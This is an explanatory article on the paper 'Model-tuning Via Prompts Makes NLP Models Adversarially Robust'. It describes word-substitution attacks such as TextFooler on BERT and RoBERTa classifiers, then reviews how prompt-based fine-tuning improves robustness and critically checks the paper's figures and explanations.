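# Model-tuning Via Prompts: Pratyush Maini and co-authors on making text classifiers harder to fool

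## What weakness in fine-tuned language models did the paper address?

In natural language processing (NLP), the standard way to adapt a pretrained language model to text classification (sorting texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews) is to add a few new layers on top and train the whole stack on labelled examples. The resulting classifiers score well on ordinary test data, but they often change their answer when someone swaps a few words for near-synonyms or misspells one. To reduce this weakness, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) proposed a different way of adapting the model, called model-tuning via prompts (MVP), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*.

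### Masked language models and the classification head

Pretraining a masked language model involves replacing some words in ordinary text with a special token, [MASK], and adjusting the model's weights to make the original word more probable at each gap. The two most relevant models here are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 retraining of the same design on more data. Both process a whole passage at once, so they use the words after a gap as well as those before it. A masked language model ends with a word-prediction layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score for the gap.

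Each input also starts with a second special token, [CLS], short for "classification". The model's final layer produces a vector for each token (768 numbers in the "base" sizes of BERT and RoBERTa). Because [CLS] doesn't stand for any word, practitioners use its vector as a summary of the whole text.

The standard recipe, which Raman and colleagues call MLP-FT, discards the word-prediction layer and classifies the text from that summary. In RoBERTa-base, the pretrained layers produce 768 numbers at [CLS], and a dense layer multiplies them by a 768 × 768 matrix to give 768 new numbers. After a simple nonlinear function, an output layer of 768 × C weights turns these into C scores, one for each class, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The two new layers form the classification head, a small multilayer perceptron (hence "MLP"). For BERT, the head is just the output layer.

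The head's weights are not pretrained and start at random values. The dense layer has 589,824 of them and the output layer has another 3,072 for a task with four classes, which together make up about half a percent of RoBERTa-base's 125 million weights. Fine-tuning (the "FT") then adjusts the pretrained and new weights together on the labelled examples. Raman and colleagues attribute part of the fragility to these randomly initialized layers.

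### How an attack on a text classifier works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, supposedly without changing its meaning, so that the model gets it wrong. Changes to an image can be too faint for a person to notice, but changes to text are always visible, so attackers settle for ones that wouldn't bother a reader. The practice is older than the research on it. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) note in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that spammers have long misspelled words to get past email filters while keeping the message readable.

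TextFooler, an attack that runs in a loop, became a standard test of this kind. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and can only submit texts and read the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.

1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If *F*(*X*) is that confidence for the text *X*, the importance of a word *w* is *F*(*X*) − *F*(*X* without *w*). Should the deletion alone flip the prediction, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. It then removes stop words such as "the" from the ranking.
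2. Find substitutes. For the most important word, the program collects up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors that other researchers had tuned to place synonyms close together.
3. Check grammar and meaning. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech, puts each one into the sentence, and compares the new sentence with the old using a separate model that measures similarity of meaning. Candidates below a threshold drop out.
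4. Test the target. If any surviving candidate flips the prediction, the program picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Jin and colleagues give one example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" was enough to switch a classifier's label from negative to positive.

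The attack sharply reduced the accuracy of even BERT, the strongest model Jin and colleagues tested. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% with 22% of the words changed. On IMDB, a dataset of much longer film reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. The ranking step caused most of the drop on AG News. When the same share of words was changed but the words were chosen at random, BERT still got 80.8% right. This suggests that BERT copes fairly well with word substitution unless it targets the few words on which its answer depends.

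The altered texts may not always keep their meaning. Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, but Jin and colleagues list some plain failures, such as a man who "shows" ransom money in the original and "testify" it in the altered version. When the meaning has really changed, a model is not wrong to change its answer, but the score still counts this as a mistake.

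Raman and colleagues used three attacks besides TextFooler. The first, TextBugger, from *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), combines small typing errors with word swaps, but Raman and colleagues ran only the word swaps, which draw substitutes from each word's five nearest neighbours. BERT-Attack, from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), gets its substitutes from a masked language model, so that they suit the surrounding sentence as well as the word they replace. The adversarial misspellings of Pruthi and colleagues swap, drop, add or mistype letters inside words. One well-chosen edit of this kind per sentence cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

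These attacks are still used. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) ran TextFooler against BERT-base and reported that accuracy fell from 48% to 3%. However, 48% is no better than guessing on their two-class task, so the result is little evidence of how robust a properly trained BERT is.

### Clean and robust accuracy

This kind of testing measures a classifier's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change the prediction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this accuracy under attack in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. An input the model misclassifies before the attack lowers both measures.

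Pruthi and colleagues define ideal robust accuracy as the share of test sentences that the model labels correctly under every permitted alteration. In practice, no attack tries them all, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. TextFooler and the other attacks search greedily, fixing one change before looking for the next, so they can miss a combination that would have worked. A robust accuracy of 40% therefore means that a particular attack failed on 40% of the inputs, and a more thorough search over the same alterations could lower the figure.

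Researchers also have to run the attack afresh against every model they test, because sentences altered to fool one model may not fool another. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with TextFooler, which cut its accuracy to 5.7%, and saved the altered sentences. They then retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new model scored 45.4% on the saved sentences, an apparent gain of about 40 percentage points, although no defence had been added. When they ran TextFooler directly against the new model, it scored 3.5%. Several earlier papers had reported results on saved examples, and some had not made clear which procedure they followed.

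### Defences before MVP

By 2023 researchers had proposed a good many defences, and Raman and colleagues compared MVP with three of them.

FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training. At each training step, it shifts the vectors that represent the input words in a direction that raises the model's error, repeats this several times, and trains the model on the result. It extends FreeLB (2020), which kept the shifts within a small radius. Li and colleagues removed that limit in their 2021 benchmark and repeated the shift more times.

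*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the training objective. One penalises word vectors for carrying information the task does not need, and the other ties the sentence's summary vector to words that matter for the task but are hard for an attacker to exploit.

AMDA, a method from Si and colleagues, runs an attack on the training set and adds the altered texts to it with their correct labels. It then creates more artificial examples by blending the internal representations of pairs of texts, along with their labels.

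Li and colleagues tested all of these on BERT in their 2021 benchmark, with AMDA under the name MixADA. Their AG News results, in percent:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AMDA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
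| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

All of the defences help, and none reduces clean accuracy much. Their relative strength depends on the attack: FreeLB++ is far ahead on the first two but slightly behind the method it is based on for the third. Even the best defence loses more than 40% of the test items under TextFooler. Raman and colleagues also estimate that training with earlier defences takes five to ten times as much computation as standard fine-tuning.

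FreeLB++ looks much weaker in the MVP paper. Its accuracy on AG News against TextFooler is 43.5% there, compared with 37.5% for undefended BERT, a gain of 6 points rather than the 32 in the table. Differences in attack settings may explain part of the gap. But Raman and colleagues also describe FreeLB++ as taking 10 steps, while Li and colleagues used 30 on AG News, the number at which robust accuracy peaked in their tests. If the MVP comparison used 10 steps, it probably understates how well the strongest rival performs.

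All three date from before 2023, but the family is still in use. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes the original FreeLB as a baseline.

### What prompting had been for

Unlike these defences, MVP leaves the training data alone. It drops the classification head and has the model fill in a blank with a word that stands for the class. Classifying text this way was already familiar in 2023, but people used it for other purposes.

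Earlier work used word prediction to help models learn from very few examples. In *Exploiting Cloze-Questions for Few-Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2021), Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze rewrote each input as a sentence with a gap and fine-tuned the model to fill it with the right word. Tianyu Gao, Adam Fisch and Danqi Chen took up the approach in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2021) and automated the search for good wordings. The approach is attractive because the word-prediction layer already works, whereas a few dozen labelled texts are very little data for training half a million random weights.

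The other purpose was to let one stored copy of a model serve many tasks. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang froze the whole model and learned only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. These vectors act as a prompt, though they don't correspond to actual words.

Nobody had fine-tuned an entire model through a prompt, on a full-sized training set, to make it harder to fool. Raman and colleagues suggest this is because prompting barely changes clean accuracy when there is plenty of data. Their BERT classifiers for AG News score 93.7% with either method. Most people looked only at clean accuracy, so they would have seen no reason to give up the classification head.

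### The paper and its versions

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* has two equal first authors, Mrigank Raman and Pratyush Maini, and three other co-authors, Zico Kolter, Zachary Lipton and Danish Pruthi. Lipton and Pruthi had both worked on the misspellings attack four years earlier. The group posted the first version on arXiv in March 2023. Later that year they gave a talk on the paper at a workshop on adversarial machine learning at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The final version appeared in December at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

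The first version of "Model-tuning Via Prompts", a workshop paper, covered three datasets: AG News, the film-review sentences of SST-2, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It used two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger. The published version adds two datasets, DBPedia14, which has 14 classes, and MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also adds BERT-Attack and misspellings as attacks. The abstracts of both versions report the same average gains of 8 percentage points over standard methods and 3.5 over the best earlier defences.

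## How does model-tuning via prompts work, and how much does it help?

MVP keeps the word-prediction layer that standard fine-tuning discards, and it adds words to the input instead of adding layers to the model. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with the review "the acting is pathetic". MVP appends "the movie is [MASK]", and the model scores every word in its vocabulary for the blank. The word "bad" gets 91% of the probability and "good" gets 5%, so MVP classifies the review as negative.

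### From template to class

The full procedure uses several templates and can use several words for each class.

1. Add a template. The program puts a fixed piece of text containing [MASK] before or after the input. It does this separately for each template, so one input becomes several versions.
2. Score the candidate answers. These are the words that stand for the classes, such as "great", "good" and "amazing" for a positive review. For each version of the input, the word-prediction layer gives every candidate a logit, which is a raw score before conversion to a probability.
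3. Keep the best candidate for each class. If "great" scores higher than "good" and "amazing", only its score counts.
4. Average each class's best scores over all the templates.
5. Pick the class with the highest average.

Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights through this same route, on the full training set.

In the main experiments, Raman and colleagues used four templates and only one candidate per class, so step 3 involved no choice. The candidates were plain class names: "positive" and "negative" for the film reviews of SST-2, "true" and "false" for the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and "politics", "business", "sports" and "technology" for AG News. They took the templates from a public collection of prompts or modelled them on it, and did not search for better wordings. For both SST-2 and BoolQ, one of the four templates is just the blank.

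The first version of *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* gives the score of a class *c* for an input *x* as a formula:

p(y = c | x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ maxᵢ p([MASK] = a_ic | x_t)

Here T is the set of templates, x_t is the input with template t added, and a_ic is the i-th candidate for class c. The formula averages probabilities, but the published text describes averaging logits.

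Using logits instead of probabilities makes no difference within a single template, because the word with the higher logit also has the higher probability. But it can change the average across templates. A word's probability depends on the scores of all the other words in the vocabulary, so if a template makes quite different words likely, both class words get tiny probabilities and that template hardly affects the mean. With logits, each template's influence depends on the gap between the class words' scores, however unlikely both words are.

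Most of the accuracies that appear in both versions are identical after rounding, which suggests that Raman and colleagues corrected the description without changing the method.

### A worked example

Raman and colleagues used the templates below for SST-2, but the logits are invented. Suppose the input is a favourable sentence from a film review.

| Template | Logit for "positive" | Logit for "negative" |
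|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment of the statement is [MASK]." | 6 | 3 |
| "[MASK]" alone | 5 | 4 |
| "This is a [MASK] statement" | 4 | 4.5 |
| "The statement is [MASK]" | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 3.5 |

On its own, "This is a [MASK] statement" would give the wrong answer by half a point, but the average over all four versions of the input still favours "positive" by 1.5 points. To flip the prediction, an attacker has to find word changes that close this 1.5-point gap, and the same changed words go into all four versions.

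These logits could produce the opposite answer under the first version's formula. If "positive" and "negative" together have 90% of the probability in "This is a [MASK] statement" but only 1% in each of the other templates, the average probability is about 0.09 for "positive" and 0.14 for "negative", because the one template with the wrong answer outweighs the rest.

### Adding one step of adversarial training

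Plain MVP involves no adversarial training. Raman and colleagues also tested a combination, MVP + Adv, that trains the model on slightly shifted inputs.

Words are discrete, so a program can't move "good" a small distance in the direction that most harms the prediction. It can do this to the word's vector, known as its embedding. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, gave a formula for the shift:

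r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

Here, s is the embeddings of the whole text, and y is its correct label. The gradient g points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the correct label fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction that lowers it fastest. Dividing by ‖g‖₂, the ordinary (L2) length of the gradient, leaves a vector of length 1, which ε scales to the desired size. Training teaches the model to give the correct label for s + r as well as for s.

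Miyato and colleagues replaced the computed adversarial shifts with random ones on IMDB film reviews, and every adversarial version did better than every random one. They explain that the space has so many dimensions that a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient and so barely affects the error.

They proposed the method only as a way to make classifiers generalise better, not as a defence, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no actual word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings. Later work on FreeLB++ and related methods showed that training on such shifts also helps against word swaps.

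MVP + Adv shifts the embeddings of each training example in a single step, with a maximum L2 length of 1. Raman and colleagues found this limit more stable than limiting the largest change to any one coordinate. They left the template's embeddings unchanged, so the shift affects only the text an attacker could alter. For comparison, they applied the same step to the standard classifier and called the result MLP-FT + Adv.

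### How the comparison worked

All the main results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, tested on a fixed set of 1,000 inputs per dataset. The word-swap attacks could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on the other datasets.

These limits come from the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, who chose 10% for IMDB because its reviews are long, averaging 208 words against 44 for an AG News item. SST-2 consists of single sentences from reviews. Miyato and colleagues report an average of 20 words for a similar set of film-review snippets, and at that length a 10% limit allows only two changes, compared with about 13 in a typical AG News item. Robust accuracy on SST-2 therefore measures resistance to a much smaller attack, though this doesn't bias comparisons between models on the same dataset.

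Raman and colleagues also limited two of the attacks, which are very slow, to a fixed number of model queries per input: 100 for BERT-Attack and 300 for the misspellings attack. The BERT-Attack limit is tight, since the attack used an average of 339 queries when Li and colleagues ran it on AG News against an undefended BERT. The high scores under BERT-Attack in the MVP paper are probably partly due to attacks running out of queries.

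Two training choices could have affected the comparison. Raman and colleagues kept the version of each adversarially trained baseline that did best under attack, but selected the other models, apparently including MVP, on clean accuracy, which favours those baselines. But they also trained MVP in batches of 8 examples and MLP-FT in batches of 32, at the same learning rate, so MVP's weights received four times as many updates in each pass through the data. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra updates from the effect of the prompt.

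### Results on RoBERTa

The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa-base, from the published version of *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. InfoBERT represents the earlier defences. According to the paper's first version, Raman and colleagues ran InfoBERT together with FreeLB++.

| Dataset and test | MLP-FT | InfoBERT | MVP | MVP + Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, clean | 93.6 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
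| SST-2, TextFooler | 40.2 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| SST-2, TextBugger | 65.4 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 70.3 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| SST-2, misspellings | 45.2 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| AG News, clean | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 42.9 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 61.8 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 79.1 | 82.4 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
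| AG News, misspellings | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ, clean | 80.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 28.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| BoolQ, TextBugger | 38.3 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 56.7 |
| BoolQ, BERT-Attack | 48.1 | 57.4 | 61.5 | 69.4 |
| BoolQ, misspellings | 42.9 | 47.3 | 51.6 | 59.7 |

Plain MVP is more robust than MLP-FT in all twelve attack tests, and their clean accuracy is nearly the same. Robustness improves by 8.1 percentage points on average, with gains of 11.3 points on BoolQ, 6.9 on AG News and 6.1 on SST-2.

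MVP's average lead over InfoBERT is 3.45 points, which matches the abstract's 3.5. The abstract attributes both averages to five datasets and three models, but these three datasets and RoBERTa alone reproduce them. The table's figure of 46.8 for MVP on BoolQ under TextBugger is doubtful, because another table in the paper has 49.8 for what should be the same model. Using 49.8 would raise both averages by a quarter of a point.

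MVP also beats the other defences in all twelve tests, though sometimes narrowly. On SST-2 with misspellings, it scores 50.5 against 50.4 for FreeLB++. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of inputs alone, so a lead of two or three points in a single test is weak evidence. MVP's lead across all twelve tests is more convincing than its lead in any one of them.

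The elaborate defences FreeLB++ and InfoBERT each average about 57.9% over the twelve tests, no better than the simple MLP-FT + Adv at 58.1%. On these figures, changing how the model produces its answer helps more than making adversarial training more complicated. That conclusion depends on the elaborate defences being well tuned, which is uncertain for FreeLB++.

MVP also works well with single-step adversarial training, which adds an average of 6.4 points to MVP and 4.9 points to MLP-FT. MVP + Adv has the highest robust accuracy in every row and loses almost no accuracy on clean text. However, TextFooler still lowers its accuracy on BoolQ from 81.1% to 52.2%.

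Raman and colleagues state that MVP + Adv improves on the best earlier methods by 7 points, a figure they kept from the paper's first version. This is too low for both versions. MVP + Adv's average lead over InfoBERT is 9.8 points in the published results and about 9.2 points based on the first version's table.

### Results on other models and datasets

With BERT-base, MVP again improves on the standard classifier. Under TextFooler, accuracy rises from 37.5% to 46.3% on AG News, from 21.8% to 31.1% on BoolQ and from 38.3% to 44.7% on SST-2. MVP + Adv reaches 53.7%, 43.1% and 47.7% on the same datasets.

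MVP's advantage over earlier defences is much smaller on BERT. Averaged over TextFooler and TextBugger, it leads InfoBERT by about 1.5 points, compared with about 4 on RoBERTa. Plain MVP's 46.3% on AG News under TextFooler is also below the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached in the 2021 benchmark. The two tests are not directly comparable, but plain MVP may not beat a well-tuned FreeLB++ on BERT.

Raman and colleagues include the two later datasets, DBPedia14 and MRPC, in their claim that MVP is more robust than earlier defences on average.

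They also tried GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it and can't use anything that comes after a gap. For this model, they put every template at the end of the input with the blank as its last word. Accuracy in percent:

| GPT-2 | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-FT | 61.0 | 20.2 | 93.7 | 27.6 |
| MLP-FT + Adv | 60.5 | 22.0 | 92.4 | 39.6 |
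| MVP | 72.5 | 28.7 | 93.8 | 31.4 |
| MVP + Adv | 71.8 | 30.1 | 93.7 | 44.0 |

On BoolQ, much of MVP's gain in robust accuracy comes from learning the task better, because its accuracy is 11.5 points higher than MLP-FT's before any attack. Some advantage remains after allowing for this, since MVP keeps about 40% of its clean accuracy under attack and MLP-FT keeps about 33%.

On AG News, contrary to the general pattern, adversarial training beats a prompt alone. The standard classifier with one-step adversarial training scores 39.6% under TextFooler, compared with 31.4% for plain MVP, and 61.3% under TextBugger, compared with 61.0%. MVP + Adv is still the most robust of the four methods.

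### Costs in training and use

Raman and colleagues report that training takes about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning, compared with five to ten times as much for earlier defences. It is not clear whether the first figure refers to plain MVP or to MVP + Adv. The adversarial step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the model, which by itself would roughly double the computation.

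MVP is also slower at making predictions, mainly because each one involves several templates. Raman and colleagues timed 2,000 predictions on IMDB reviews, one at a time. The standard classifier took 23.25 seconds, MVP with one template took 24.45 (5% longer), and MVP with four templates took 35.65 (53% longer, or about 6 milliseconds more per review). The slowdown of 1.45 times that they report compares MVP with four templates to MVP with one.

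## Why would dropping the classification head make a model harder to fool?

Raman and colleagues tested three possible explanations for MVP's robustness. The first is that MVP doesn't add a new classification head, whose random weights would damage what the model learned in pretraining. The second, which they call task alignment, is that MVP has the model fill in a blank, a task it already practised in pretraining. The third is that the candidate answers help through their meaning, since a word like "true" is related to the class it stands for.

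Maini and his co-authors conclude that random weights and poor task alignment explain most of the standard classifier's weakness, and that the meaning of the candidate words hardly matters. Their tables support the claim about candidate words and part of the claim about random weights. The case for task alignment is weaker, because much of MVP's lead comes from averaging over several templates.

### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

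The idea that random weights do damage comes from research on image classifiers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning a whole model with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a new output layer. On test images similar to the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On different kinds of images, such as photographs when the model was trained on sketches, fine-tuning dropped to 59.3%, while linear probing dropped less, to 66.2%.

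They explain this with a model of two linear layers. The pretrained layer turns an input *x* into features B*x*, and the head *v* combines these into an output *v*ᵀB*x*. If the output for a training example is too high by *e*, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2*e* *v* *x*ᵀ. Training therefore changes the features only along input directions that occur in the training data. The head adapts to the changed features, so it fits the unchanged ones badly.

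Suppose, for example, that each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the head only needs to multiply it by 2. However, x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Linear probing learns a head weight of 2 and gives the correct output for all inputs. Fine-tuning with very small steps, starting from a head weight of 0, changes both layers at once and settles on a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂ and a head weight of about 1.25. The output is about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for all the training examples but wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

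As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues tested fitting the classification head first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the head would start fine-tuning at 2, leaving no error to correct, so the feature would not change. On one of their image datasets, this procedure moved the features roughly a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. It also had the best average accuracy on the unfamiliar images, at 68.9%.

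Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the analysis to language models in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the prediction errors at the start of fine-tuning, so a head that already predicts well causes less change. They also found that linear probing makes the head's weights larger. With larger weights, a smaller change in the features produces the same change in the output.

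This work is about unfamiliar data, and the evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) attacked image classifiers with tiny pixel changes. Fitting the head first raised accuracy under attack from 15.6% to 21.4% on one dataset, but lowered it from 41.6% to 19.3% on another and from 2.3% to 0.2% on a third.

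*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average gain of 2.44 points in robust accuracy from a similar procedure. But Hua and Gu's team started from image models that had been adversarially pretrained, unlike BERT and RoBERTa.

### Testing heads with fewer random weights

Raman and colleagues tested the random-weights explanation by attacking four variants of the RoBERTa classifier with word swaps. All four classify from the [CLS] vector, as the standard method does.

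- ProjectCLS removes the dense layer and connects a random output layer directly to [CLS].
- CLSPrompt adds no new weights. It applies the pretrained word-prediction layer to [CLS] and compares the scores of the candidate answers there.
- LPFT has the same layers as ProjectCLS, but its output weights start from a logistic regression fitted to the frozen [CLS] vectors.
- DenseLPFT starts with the same fitted output weights as LPFT but keeps the random dense layer.

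The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Method | Random layers at the start | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-FT | Dense and output | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| DenseLPFT | Dense | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| CLSPrompt | None | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 |
| ProjectCLS | Output | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 |
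| LPFT | None | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 |

Every variant is more robust than MLP-FT, and the three without a random dense layer do best. Under TextFooler, those three gain 8 to 9 points on BoolQ but only about 4 on AG News.

The paper's text overstates some of these gains. It reports that DenseLPFT is over 10% more robust than MLP-FT, but the differences in the table range from just over 1 point to 5.7 points. It also reports average gains of about 8% for ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt, but that is the average for BoolQ alone, and the average across both datasets is about 6 points.

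The results suggest that the random dense layer makes the model easier to fool and that a random output layer is fairly harmless. LPFT differs from ProjectCLS only in starting with fitted rather than random output weights, and their TextFooler scores are within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets. LPFT does a little better under TextBugger, by 0.8 points on BoolQ and 2.0 on AG News. If feature distortion worked here as it does in the two-layer model, fitting the output weights first should have made a clearer difference.

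CLSPrompt's score suggests that the problem is the dense layer's random weights, not the extra layer itself. RoBERTa's word-prediction layer contains a dense layer of the same size, but with pretrained weights.

DenseLPFT is harder to interpret. The logistic regression fits its weights to the [CLS] vectors, but in DenseLPFT those weights receive the output of a random dense layer, so the fit no longer applies. DenseLPFT still beats MLP-FT, possibly because the fitted weights are larger, which would reduce the change in the features if Tomihari and Sato are right. Raman and colleagues measured only accuracy, not how far the features moved, so their results can't confirm this.

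The dense layer also can't explain MVP's advantage on BERT, whose standard head doesn't have one. For AG News and SST-2, MVP gains about as much under TextFooler on BERT as on RoBERTa, which does have the layer. The gain is clearly larger on RoBERTa only for BoolQ, at 14.7 points against 9.3. Something else must help MVP on BERT, and the published results don't show whether it is task alignment, averaging over templates or a difference in training.

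### Removing the pretraining

To test task alignment, Raman and colleagues used both methods to train a RoBERTa model with no pretraining, with a single template for MVP. If MVP's advantage comes from repeating the pretraining task, it should disappear in a model that was never trained on that task.

The advantage did disappear. On BoolQ under TextFooler, MVP scored 11.7% and MLP-FT scored 14.8%. On AG News, they scored 12.2% and 13.4%. These differences are too small to show that MLP-FT is better, since the BoolQ scores had standard deviations of 2.7 and 4.3 points over three training runs. The two methods were also about equal on clean text, at roughly 67% on BoolQ and 90% on AG News.

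Raman and colleagues conclude that alignment with the pretraining task is crucial. But MVP should also have no advantage in a model without pretraining if the random-weights explanation is correct, because such a model has no learned features for a random head to damage, and its word-prediction layer is as random as any new head.

Maini and co-authors partly concede this, noting that the result doesn't contradict the random-weights explanation, which applies only to pretrained models. For the same reason, the result can't support task alignment over random weights. It does show that MVP's advantage depends on pretraining in some way.

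### Candidates and templates without meaning

Raman and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the class names mattered by replacing them with unrelated first names. On BoolQ, "jack" and "john" stood for the two answers, and on AG News, "jack", "john", "ann" and "ruby" stood for the four topics. Robust accuracy under TextFooler fell only from 42.9% to 42.1% on BoolQ and from 51.5% to 50.3% on AG News.

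They then used empty slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which have no meaning, and the BoolQ score was still 41.2%. With a full training set, the model can evidently learn to connect almost any output with a class. The choice of words does matter a lot when prompting with few or no examples.

These results seem to conflict with the random-weights explanation, because the vector for "jack" is no better a starting point for recognising true answers than a random vector. Raman and colleagues reply that only a few weights have to be relearned. Giving two words a new use on BoolQ means relearning 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, as many as in the random output layer of ProjectCLS, whereas the dense layer has nearly 400 times as many. They also point out that real class names still do slightly better than first names or empty slots, as their explanation would suggest, but a difference of one or two points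 is weak evidence.

The template's wording also matters little. Raman and colleagues trained MVP on BoolQ with one template at a time and attacked it with TextFooler.

| Template | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Answer to the question is [MASK]" | 38.5 |
| "The answer is [MASK]" | 38.1 |
| "Ruby emerald [MASK]" | 36.8 |
| "[MASK]" alone | 36.1 |
| "I think [MASK]" | 35.9 |

"Ruby emerald" is a random pair of words, yet it does better than two of the four templates from the main experiments.

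Raman and colleagues use the meaningless candidates to argue for task alignment. MVP with empty slots has about as many new weights as ProjectCLS but scores 41.2%, compared with 37.4% for ProjectCLS, and they attribute the difference to filling in a blank. However, they state that all their MVP models average over four templates. That almost certainly includes these runs, since no single template in the table scores above 38.5%. ProjectCLS processes each text only once, so averaging could explain the difference.

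### Comparing MVP with one template

A fairer comparison uses MVP with a single template. On BoolQ under TextFooler, the four templates from the main experiments score between 35.9% and 38.5% when used alone, with a mean of 37.1%. The three variants without a random dense layer have the same mean, and two of them use no prompt. This suggests that MVP with one template does no better on this test than a standard classifier without its dense layer, though that is an interpretation of the published tables, and Raman and colleagues don't draw the same conclusion.

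More templates bring a further gain, especially on BoolQ (robust accuracy in percent):

| MVP on RoBERTa | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| 2 templates | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| 3 templates | 40.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| 4 templates | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| 4 templates, 4 candidates per class | 46.1 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 69.8 |

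Raman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fooling several templates at once. They say extra candidates help for a similar reason, because an attacker has to make every word that stands for the correct class less likely. With only one template, though, going from one candidate to four raises the BoolQ score by just 1.5 points, to 37.4%.

MVP beats MLP-FT by 14.7 points on BoolQ under TextFooler. Averaging over four templates instead of using one accounts for 7.0 of those points, nearly half. This is the highest estimate of averaging's contribution, because the single template used for comparison, "I think [MASK]", is the weakest of the four. Compared with the best single template, averaging adds 4.4 points, or 30% of the gain.

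The prompt itself may matter more on AG News. With one template, MVP scores 48.6% under TextFooler, compared with 46.5% to 47.2% for the three variants. This lead is small given the variation between training runs, and under TextBugger it shrinks to 0.1 points over LPFT. Averaging over four templates accounts for about a third of MVP's total gain under TextFooler. The gain from adding templates is also less steady than on BoolQ, since three templates do slightly worse than one.

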